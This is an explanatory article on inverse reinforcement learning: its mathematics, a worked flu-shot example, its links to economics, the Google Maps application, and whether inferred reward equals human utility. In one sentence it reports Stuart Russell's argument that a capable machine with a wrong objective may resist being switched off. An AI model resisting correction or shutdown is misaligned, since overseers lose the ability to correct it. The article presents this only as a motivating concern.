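# Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption that human reward is human utility

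## Reward, value, utility and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. An observer assumes that the agent acts to maximise some numerical reward, then searches for the reward that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the programmer knows the rewards, and a program learns by trial and error which actions bring more of them. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the rewards.

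Economists and engineers have long used this kind of inference, and AI safety researchers also use it to let machines learn what people value. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls IRL the primary paradigm of value learning for AI and adds that the field ordinarily takes a person's reward function to be their utility function in a different formalism. Whether that is right depends on the meanings of "reward", "value" and "utility", which overlap a good deal in everyday English but name different quantities in the theory.

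### Reward, return and value

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. It has five parts, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as follows:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
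- a reward function R;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the description of the present state has to include anything in the past that still matters. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action.

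A reward is a number assigned to a single step, leaving out whatever the step leads to later. In some definitions it depends only on the state, in others on the state and the action, and in others also on the state that follows. A reward function in this sense is part of a model and need not match a reward signal, which is a physical quantity such as the brain activity that drives learning.

The return is the sum of the rewards along one whole history, with later rewards scaled down by the discount factor:

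return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 20 two steps from now counts as 0.81 × 20, or 16.2. With γ = 1, it counts as the full 20.

An agent choosing an action does not yet know which history will follow, so it needs an average over the possible ones. This is the job of the value function. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy the two are linked by an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

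V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

The term in brackets is Q(s, a), the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probability. A step can therefore have a low reward but a high value if good things tend to follow it, as with a trip to the dentist or a vaccination.

### Miriam's choice

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. She wants to be vaccinated because she wants not to have the flu. We can model her decision as a small MDP, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The shot has a reward of −1, for the sore arm and the lost hour, and flu has a reward of −20. Her risk of flu this winter is 20% without the shot and 5% with it. One winter is short enough to ignore discounting, so γ = 1.

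Miriam has two actions, and each can end in two ways. That makes four possible histories:

| History | Probability, given her action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Shot, no flu | 95% | −1 |
| Shot, then flu | 5% | −21 |
| No shot, no flu | 80% | 0 |
| No shot, then flu | 20% | −20 |

The expected return with the shot is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−21), which is −2. Without it, the expected return is 0.20 × (−20), which is −4, so the best policy is to have the shot. In the worst of the four histories, she has the shot and catches flu anyway. That would be bad luck, but her decision would still have been right given what she knew.

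The reward on the step at which Miriam becomes vaccinated is −1, because the shot itself is a nuisance. The expected return from choosing it is −2. The total value to her of being vaccinated, compared with going without, is +2, because the shot takes 15 percentage points off the risk of a loss of 20, which is worth 3, and the nuisance subtracts 1. The reward and the total value have opposite signs, so whether being vaccinated is good or bad for Miriam depends on which of the two the question is about.

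### Preference and utility

Preference and utility come from an older tradition than reinforcement learning. A preference is a comparison, such as Miriam's preference for a healthy winter over a winter with flu. Utility puts numbers on such comparisons. Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) traces the idea to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who treated value as an internal quantity, which he called utility, rather than an external one, typically money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational preference, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). They proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

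In this theory, people rank gambles as well as outcomes. Having the shot is a gamble with a 95% chance of the first history in the table and a 5% chance of the second. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected number. The four returns in the table do this for Miriam, but so do other sets of numbers. Adding 21 to each return gives the four histories 20, 0, 21 and 1. The expected utilities are then 19 with the shot and 17 without it, so she still chooses the shot. Both the zero point and the unit of measurement are arbitrary.

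Miriam's example was built so that the utility of a history equals its return. The definition of utility does not require this, since a utility function can assign numbers to whole histories even when those numbers cannot be divided into amounts earned at each step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Philosophers mostly read this as advice about how people should decide, but classical economists have often used the theory to describe how people do decide. IRL needs the descriptive reading, or something close to it, because an observer can infer Miriam's wants from her choice only if those wants, together with her beliefs about the risks, produced the choice.

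### The inverse problem

Solving an MDP ordinarily means computing a policy from the transition probabilities and the rewards. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave it a mathematical treatment and the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer is given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the agent's behaviour, either as a complete policy or as a finite set of recorded histories, and must find a reward function for which that behaviour is optimal.

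Suppose an observer knows Miriam's risks and sees her get the shot, but does not know how bad either the shot or the flu is for her. Call these disutilities c and f. If she chose the better option, then c + 0.05f is at most 0.20f, so f is at least 6⅔ times c. This single choice gives the observer only a loose lower bound, since the true ratio is 20. The inference also assumes that Miriam believes the same risks the observer does and that she chose well given those risks.

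Ng and Russell named two purposes for IRL. One is scientific, to find out what reward function a natural system is optimising. Arora and Doshi report that Russell had proposed IRL for this purpose in 1998, as a source of computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write by hand. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as the standard animal examples. Often a scientist can list the factors that matter to a creature but doesn't know how it trades them off. Miriam's observer likewise knows that sore arms and flu both matter to her, but not how much weight she gives each.

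The other purpose is practical: to get a machine to do a job when nobody knows how to write the reward function for it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats the example of scrambling an egg from earlier work on robots. People can demonstrate this task far more easily than they can define its reward. In a well-known early application, described by Arora and Doshi, researchers recorded an expert flying a remote-controlled helicopter, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used the result to train a controller for advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Developers used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better by the developers' measure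 of quality.

A machine could also copy the demonstrator's policy directly, without inferring a reward function. This is imitation learning, and it may be enough for a fixed task in a fixed setting. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Miriam's case shows why it is transferable. Suppose that in a mild winter her risk of flu is 4% without the shot and 1% with it. Her expected cost is then 1.2 with the shot and 0.8 without, so she should skip it. A machine that had copied her policy would still book the appointment, but one that had learned her two costs would recalculate and not book it.

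But the advantage depends on learning the right rewards. An observer who assumed that Miriam got a reward of +2 for being vaccinated and had no concern about flu could fully explain her first choice, but would wrongly predict her choice in a mild winter.

### Earlier work in economics

Economists had been solving a version of the same problem for over a decade before Russell gave it a name. In 1987 John Rust published a method for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, extending to decisions over time the models of single choices that Daniel McFadden had introduced in 1973. (A related question in control theory is older still. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objective a given controller is optimal for.) Rust's field, dynamic discrete choice, also uses Markov decision processes, and Rawat and Rust show that its equations have converged with those of modern IRL. The field has its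 own explanation for why people's behaviour looks partly random, which is that they optimise exactly but the economist sees only some of what they see.

Economists mainly want inferred preferences so they can predict behaviour under conditions that have never occurred. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so past data show almost nothing about the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This is the mild-winter argument applied to a whole country, and it works only if the estimated preferences stay the same when the tax changes.

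### From demonstrations to human values

Russell was largely responsible for extending inverse reinforcement learning from helicopters to human values. He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build a machine to achieve an objective that they supply. He argues that outside artificial settings such as board games, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his daughter. Russell also argues that a capable machine with a wrong objective may resist correction, because being switched off would stop it from achieving that objective.

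Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), as Rohin Shah summarises it in a newsletter, offers three principles for a different kind of machine. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell uses "behaviour" broadly, to include requests, commands, failures to act, and even the artefacts and institutions people have made.

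IRL is relevant to the third principle because it gives a machine a method of inferring preferences from behaviour. Russell and several colleagues built all three principles into a two-player model called an assistance game, or cooperative IRL, in which a person and a machine both work to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Unlike the observed pilot or driver, the person in this game can try to teach the machine through their choice of actions.

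IRL is appealing partly because there is so much evidence it could use. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out that almost any record of human behavior is potential data, from history books to the logs of a social network. They expect most of it to be hard to use, though, because such records are not already divided into states and actions.

Russell's principles concern a person's preferences, by which he means a ranking of "lotteries over complete futures". That is the language of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An IRL algorithm instead returns a number for each single step. The literature tends to join the two with an "or", as if they were interchangeable. Steinhardt and Evans write that "a reward function or utility function" represents human values, and Rawat and Rust define the term r(s, a) in their equations as "the reward or utility function".

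## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

To infer a person's reward function, an observer starts with a Markov decision process that is complete except for its rewards, and with recorded histories of the person's behaviour, called demonstrations. The standard version of the problem, as Arora and Doshi define it, also assumes the observer has recorded every state and action without error.

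The observer's data don't show how behaviour depends on reward, so the observer has to assume a rule that turns a person's rewards and beliefs into behaviour. This rule is called the human model, or planner. In the simplest human model, the person knows the true transition probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected return.

The observer then searches a family of reward functions, which may take the form of a separate number for each state, a weighted sum of a few features, or a neural network. For each candidate, the observer works out how a person with those rewards would behave, compares this with the demonstrations, and adjusts the rewards to improve the match. Rawat and Rust describe the procedure as two nested loops, an outer search over reward functions and an inner calculation that solves the MDP for each of them. The inference takes a lot of computation because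 the observer must solve the MDP again after every adjustment to the rewards.

Checking the result is also difficult because the true rewards are normally unknown. Even in a simulation, where the researcher wrote the rewards, Arora and Doshi advise against comparing two reward functions number by number, because doubling every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Counting the states in which two policies differ can also mislead, because one wrong action at a critical moment may ruin the task. They recommend comparing how much true reward each policy earns.

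### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell began with the most favourable case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy and the policy is optimal. The reward functions consistent with that policy are those that satisfy a single inequality, which can be derived in three short steps.

Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the person takes a1 in every state. For any action a, let P_a be its table of transition probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. R and V are columns with one number per state.

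The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. For all states at once, this is

V = R + γP_a1 V

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_a1)^(−1) R

The next step uses the assumption that the policy is optimal. In any state, the reward for being there is the same whichever action the person takes, so only the value of the next state can make one action better than another. As Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, a1 is therefore optimal everywhere exactly when

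P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a

Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(−1) R ≥ 0

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. R is the unknown list of rewards. The middle factor equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another and following the person's policy. Multiplying these visits by the rewards gives the value of each state. The left factor is the difference between the transition probabilities for a1 and those for a. The product is what the person would lose, in each state, by taking action a once and then returning to the usual policy. If the policy is optimal, this loss is never negative.

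In Miriam's case, let the reward be −c in the state of having had the shot and −f in the state of having flu. Her history ends after one winter, so we can set γ = 1. The value of being vaccinated is then −c − 0.05f, and the value of being unvaccinated is −0.20f. At the moment of choice, the condition requires the first value to be at least as large as the second, so 0.15f ≥ c. This is the same bound as before, with flu at least 6⅔ times as bad as the shot.

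A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the condition, because any matrix multiplied by a column of zeros gives zeros, and 0 ≥ 0. If nothing matters to a person, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. More data cannot rule out this solution, since the derivation already assumed knowledge of the full policy. Many other reward functions also satisfy the condition.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addresses it with a heuristic, which is to pick the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. A computer can do this efficiently by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. This rules out the zero reward, which doesn't separate the policies at all. But the reward function with the largest margin need not be the true one. If Miriam's observer assumes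 that f and c each lie between 0 and 20, the margin 0.15f − c is greatest when f is 20 and c is 0. The observer gets the value for the flu right but wrongly concludes that the shot is no trouble at all.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to use demonstrations without identifying the true reward function. Their example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and many other things. They said that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the reward function for driving well. In a footnote they suggested that the true one might be "our 'personal happiness'", which is hard to express as a function of the state of the road.

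They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The features φ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and the unknown weights w set how much each one matters. Adding up the features along a journey, with discounting, and averaging over journeys gives the feature expectations of a policy:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

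The expected return of the policy is then w·μ(π). If a machine's policy has the same feature expectations as the human driver's, it has the same expected return for every possible w, including the true one. If the feature expectations are within a distance ε and w has length at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

The algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
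2. Find the weights for which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the procedure ends, the machine can choose at random among the collected policies, with probabilities that bring its feature expectations close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure stops after a limited number of rounds and calculated how many demonstrations are enough. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the chosen features, performance falls only in proportion to the part the features leave out. The procedure does not require the demonstrator to be optimal.

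This removes the need to pick the right reward function if the goal is to perform as well as the demonstrator on the same task. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function. Anyone who wants to know what the driver values still has to pick the right one.

Imperfect behaviour makes that problem worse. Suppose the observer follows Miriam through many similar winters and sees her get the shot in 88% of them. Her feature expectations are 0.88 shots and 0.068 cases of flu per winter, and a machine that books the shot 88% of the time will match both. But someone who always takes the best action will mix two options only if they are equally good. For this policy to be optimal, flu would have to be exactly 6⅔ times as bad as the shot, or neither could matter. The observer would have to conclude this even though Miriam chose the shot about seven times as often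 as she skipped it.

### Boltzmann rationality

The usual solution is a human model that allows for mistakes. In Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises with its expected return:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. Whenever β is above 0, the worse an action is, the less likely the person is to choose it.

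Miriam's expected return is −2 with the shot and −4 without it. With β = 1, her probability of having the shot is

exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.88

With β = 0.5 it would be 0.73, and with β = 2 it would be 0.98.

To work backwards, the observer takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. The denominators cancel, leaving β times the difference in expected return:

log(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99, or about 2

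With β = 1, the observer learns that the shot is worth 2 more to Miriam than going without. Her imperfect choices are more informative than perfect ones would have been. If she had taken the shot every winter, the observer would know only that the difference is above zero.

The result still depends on the value of β that the observer assumed. If β were 2, the same frequency would imply a difference of 1. The difference in expected return also doesn't determine the separate rewards, since 0.15f − c = 2 holds when c = 1 for the shot and f = 20 for the flu, but also when c = 0 and f = 13⅓. The formula also doesn't account for systematic errors, such as a person's consistent underestimate of the risk of flu.

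### Bayesian inference over rewards

Ng and Russell's program returns one reward function even when the evidence supports many. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead calculate a probability for each possible reward function. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each reward function before seeing any behaviour. Each observed action then raises the probability of the reward functions that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. The observer calculates how likely each action was by assuming Boltzmann rationality.

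Suppose Miriam's observer knows that the shot has a reward of −1 and thinks that flu is equally likely to have a reward of −5, −10 or −20. With β = 1, the probability that she takes the shot is 44%, 62% or 88% respectively. After the observer sees her take it once, the probabilities of the three rewards are 23%, 32% and 45%. After ten winters in which she takes it nine times, they are under 1% for −5, 12% for −10 and 87% for −20. These probabilities give the observer a best guess and a measure of how far to trust it. A machine acting for Miriam could use that measure to decide when to ask her.

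According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the older maximum-margin heuristic gives the most probable reward function under a Bayesian prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. An observer who uses the heuristic is therefore assuming that prior, perhaps without knowing it.

Ramachandran and Amir's method requires a lot of computation, because it draws a long series of sample reward functions from the updated probabilities and the observer has to solve the MDP for each one. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) noted that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple settings, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

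The original method is also inconsistent, because it expects errors at every step but computes Q from the ordinary Bellman equation, which assumes that the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. This makes no difference in Miriam's case, because she has only one choice to make. On a long route with many turnings, the errors add up, and the method gives too much probability to routes with few turnings, even when the total reward is the same.

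### Maximum causal entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues returned to feature matching and asked how to choose a policy when many match the demonstrator. They used the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the data. Choosing any other would mean assuming a pattern for which the observer has no evidence.

Entropy measures this uncertainty. For a single choice it is −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the choice is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two options. Miriam's 88% and 12% have an entropy of 0.37. Causal entropy is the discounted sum of these entropies over a history, and it counts only the randomness in the person's choices, given what the person knew at each point.

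Ziebart's first version, from 2008, used the entropy of complete histories, which also includes the randomness of the world. Gleave and Toyer explain that this adds a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. If Miriam skips the shot, her 20% risk of flu has an entropy of 0.50, while the 5% risk with the shot has an entropy of 0.20. The 2008 version would give her a bonus of 0.30 for skipping the shot because that makes her winter harder to predict. The two versions agree when the outcome of every action is certain.

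The observer's problem is now to find the policy with the highest causal entropy whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's. The standard technique for such problems attaches a weight to each constraint, which acts as a price for missing it. In this problem the weights turn out to be the weights of a reward function. The solution has three parts:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

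V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. They are the same as the ordinary Bellman equations, except that a smooth function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the maximum over actions. This function's value is always somewhat above the largest Q. The third line is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Because V now accounts for random choices at every later step, the inconsistency in the original Bayesian method disappears.

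The observer finds the weights by repeating a cycle. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, and a forward pass computes the feature expectations of the resulting policy. The observer then compares these with the demonstrator's feature expectations, raising the weight of any feature that is higher for the demonstrator and lowering the weight of any that is lower. The cycle stops when the two sets match. Rawat and Rust point out that the final weights are also the maximum-likelihood solution, meaning that they make the observed actions as probable as possible.

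The method therefore selects a single policy where feature matching left many, and it tolerates noisy demonstrations. It also needs far less computation than sampling whole reward functions. Gleave and Toyer describe extensions that learn rewards from images and from simulated robots with continuous movements. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes.

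But several sets of weights can still produce the same policy, and the algorithm may find an odd set. Suppose Miriam's observer starts with a weight of zero on both the shot and flu, and runs the cycle until the model predicts that she gets the shot 88% of the time. Choosing the shot raises her expected number of shots by 1 but lowers her expected number of flu cases by only 0.15, so the weight on the shot changes almost seven times as fast as the weight on flu. The algorithm ends with a reward of +1.96 for the shot and −0.29 for flu.

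These rewards reproduce Miriam's choices perfectly, but they imply that she enjoys injections and hardly minds being ill. In the mild winter, when her risk of illness is 4% without the shot and 1% with it, they predict that she will still have the shot 88% of the time, whereas her true rewards imply 40%.

### The same model in economics

Economists had reached the same equations by assuming that people optimise exactly but look random because they see things the economist does not. In John Rust's models, a person who takes action a in state s gets r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the part the economist cannot see, such as the effect of a free afternoon or a long queue at the clinic.

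If the hidden terms follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and are drawn afresh at each step, the probability of each action has an exact formula:

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Economists know this as the logit model. σ measures the spread of the hidden terms, and 1/σ corresponds to β. The Q in the formula satisfies the soft Bellman equations. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximum causal entropy IRL and this model of dynamic choice are nearly the same mathematical object. They also call the assumptions about the hidden terms restrictive. For example, if Miriam were afraid of needles, the fear would return every winter rather than being drawn afresh.

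The same equations can have different implications for Miriam's welfare. She skips the shot in 12% of winters. If these are mistakes, her average return is 0.88 × (−2) + 0.12 × (−4), or −2.24, which is worse than the −2 she would get by always having it. In the economists' model, she skips the shot only when something the observer cannot see makes skipping better for her. Her average return is then the soft value, log(exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or −1.87, which is better than −2. A machine designed to help her should insist on the appointment in the first case and leave her alone in the second, but it cannot tell which case applies from her choices alone.

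Maximum entropy IRL suggests another interpretation, in which the person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value unpredictability for its own sake. They mention a more plausible account by Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay (2015), in which finding out how good each option is takes effort, which entropy measures. People who investigate only as much as is worthwhile will also choose according to the logit formula, though Matejka and McKay proved this only for single choices.

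The two fields also need different things from the reward function. IRL is usually used to train a machine to do what the demonstrator does, so any reward function that produces the right behaviour is good enough. Economists want to forecast how people will respond to a new policy, and a reward function that only fits past behaviour may give the wrong forecast. The difference is one of degree, because machines can also face new conditions. A self-driving car trained in a city, for example, may also have to drive in the country.

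Economists therefore add an explicit assumption to single out one reward function. Typically they fix the reward of one action in every state, often by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", and Miriam's case shows why. Her frequencies imply that having the shot is worth 2 more than not having it. If the observer knows that flu costs 20, the lower risk of flu is worth 3, so the reward for the shot itself must be −1. If the observer instead sets the reward in the flu state to zero, because there is nothing to decide there, they attribute the whole +2 to the shot itself.

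Models of this kind can predict well when their assumptions are close to right. Rawat and Rust cite Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), who estimated such a model from the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict accurately how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

### Making the inference cheaper

Much recent work tries to avoid solving the planning problem again for every candidate reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents GenPQR, a method that separates the inference into two ordinary statistical tasks. The method builds on an approach economists have used since the 1990s, in which they first estimate how often each choice is made and then work back from those frequencies to the reward function.

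Under Boltzmann rationality, a reward of zero everywhere no longer fits every policy, because it implies that people choose evenly among their options. But another uninformative solution fits any behaviour perfectly. In this solution, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. For Miriam, the rewards are −0.13 for having the shot, −2.13 for not having it, and zero for flu. These rewards are meant to describe what she wants, but they only restate what she did.

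GenPQR starts from this solution. A program first learns to predict the person's action from the state, a classification task that gives the logarithms. The analyst then makes an assumption of the kind economists use, such as fixing the reward of one action or the average reward in each state. A few rounds of regression, or curve fitting, estimate the long-run value that follows from this assumption, and a subtraction gives the rewards. The method needs no outer search, and the analyst can use standard software for both classification and regression.

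In simulations with known rewards, the researchers compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method of the same type. With data from 1,000 simulated histories, GenPQR had an average squared error in the rewards of 0.76, compared with 1.48 for DeepPQR, and took almost 30% less time. The gap in accuracy was small when data on the reference action were plentiful, but it grew with the number of actions. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4 and GenPQR's was below 0.5. The simulated agents followed the model exactly, so these tests measure how well the method recovers rewards when its assumptions are true.

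The same work includes a proof that some questions can be answered without the true rewards. As long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same, even the empty solution gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. In Miriam's case, −0.13 minus −2.13 gives the correct difference of 2. The empty solution fails only when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, for example when the risk of flu changes.

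Other researchers have kept the goal of maximum likelihood but sped up the calculation. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrote the Bellman equation to remove the inner loop and reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold, according to Rawat and Rust.

### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023) tested several of these methods on the same real behaviour in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They treated each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, giving an MDP with about 200 million states. The rewards were mostly negative and depended on features such as expected travel time, distance, speed limit and road surface. The demonstrations were trips that users made over two weeks with navigation switched on, excluding those with loops or poor GPS data.

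Learning rewards had a practical advantage over learning a policy directly. A policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction for every possible destination, whereas one set of rewards for using each road works for all destinations. An ordinary search program can quickly find the best route from those rewards.

The researchers also found that the main methods are special cases of one algorithm. It assumes that drivers choose somewhat randomly for a set number of steps, as in the soft Bellman equations, and then take the best route. With zero random steps, this is a maximum-margin method. One step gives a version of Bayesian IRL, and an unlimited number gives maximum entropy IRL. Ten steps worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that real drivers may also plan the next stretch carefully and approximate the rest.

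They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driver's actual route exactly. For driving in nine test cities, the best version of each method had the following scores:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Maximum margin | 48.5% |
| Bayesian IRL (most probable reward only) | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 50.1% |
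| Combined method, ten steps | 50.3% |

All the IRL methods beat the hand-tuned penalties, which discouraged things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The three methods that allow for random choice performed almost equally well, and the form of the reward function mattered much more than the choice among them. With a simple weighted sum of features, these three methods matched only about 45% of trips. Most of the improvement came from adding a separate adjustable number for every road segment in the network, which brought the total to 360 million.

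Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. The model raised the share of exact matches for driving from about 43% to 50%, a relative gain of 15.9% over the hand-tuned penalties. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1%, but this figure comes only from the test cities because the researchers had no worldwide data.

These results are strong evidence that IRL can improve predictions of human behaviour on a very large scale, but weaker evidence about what drivers want, because the score measures agreement with the routes people took. Those people had navigation switched on, so some were presumably following the app's existing advice. Barnes and colleagues warn that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

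In one of their examples, a road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed, and the map data wrongly listed the road as private because of the gate. The existing penalties sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, while the drivers in the data went straight through. The model corrected for this by learning a large positive reward for the gated segment. Drivers did not value the gate itself. The reward improved the recommendations because it made up for the mistake in the map.

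## What it means to say that human reward is utility

When writers on inverse reinforcement learning say that a person's reward function is their utility function, they usually say it in passing, as a definition or a remark about vocabulary, and seldom argue for it. Their wording varies enough that they may not all mean the same thing.

### Where the identification is made

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives the most careful statement of the assumption. It treats IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the older statistical problem of finding out which events a person prefers to which others, and by how much. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suppose that an agent chooses by expected utility and receives rewards that the observer cannot see, and they explicitly assume that the agent's utility is its discounted return. Utility here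 belongs to the whole history, and a reward is one term in that return. In a footnote they call this only one of many possible assumptions and give an alternative, in which an agent collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not. For an agent that gets out, the second coin adds 0.69 to its utility and the tenth adds only 0.11, so no fixed reward per coin produces these totals.

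Other writers use the terms more loosely. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, review IRL as a way for machines to work out what others believe and want. They say they use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably because "utility" is the common word in economics and game theory, and "reward" in AI.

Steinhardt and Evans join the words reward and utility with an "or" when they discuss human values. Later in the same essay, they describe studying every night for a test as an action with negative utility "in the moment", which is a payoff on a single step. Utility in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sense covers the student's whole history, including the test result, and may well be positive.

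Rawat and Rust also use "reward" for two different quantities. They call r(s, a) the reward or utility function, but when they reduce a decision over time to a single choice, they describe Q(s, a) plus a hidden term as "the reward from action a". Unlike r(s, a), Q(s, a) includes the rewards expected later as a result of the action.

De Font-Reaulx describes identifying human reward with utility as standard, citing Ruiz-Serra and Harré's review and Arora and Doshi's survey. Only Ruiz-Serra and Harré make this identification explicitly. Arora and Doshi describe IRL as modelling another agent's preferences and write that a reward function "represents the preferences of an agent in a succinct form". This implies that reward is utility if we use the economists' definition of a utility function as a function that represents preferences.

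Two citations, one of them indirect, are weak evidence that equating human reward with utility is "standard", but the other works and critics of the practice support the claim. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list the assumptions that they think dominate work on aligning AI with human values. One is that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a "utility or reward function" can represent. They also complain that researchers switch between several meanings of "reward": how desirable a state is for its own sake, its value as a means to something else, a biological signal that promotes learning, or just a way of specifying a goal. Equating human reward with utility is therefore a standard way of speaking, but it can express different beliefs.

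### Three separate claims

Someone who says that human reward is human utility could be making any of these claims:

- The notational claim: a person's utility for a history is the sum of the rewards along it.
- The psychological claim: the inferred reward function is the one from which the person's mind computes their motivation.
- The normative claim: the inferred reward function is what a machine should maximise on the person's behalf.

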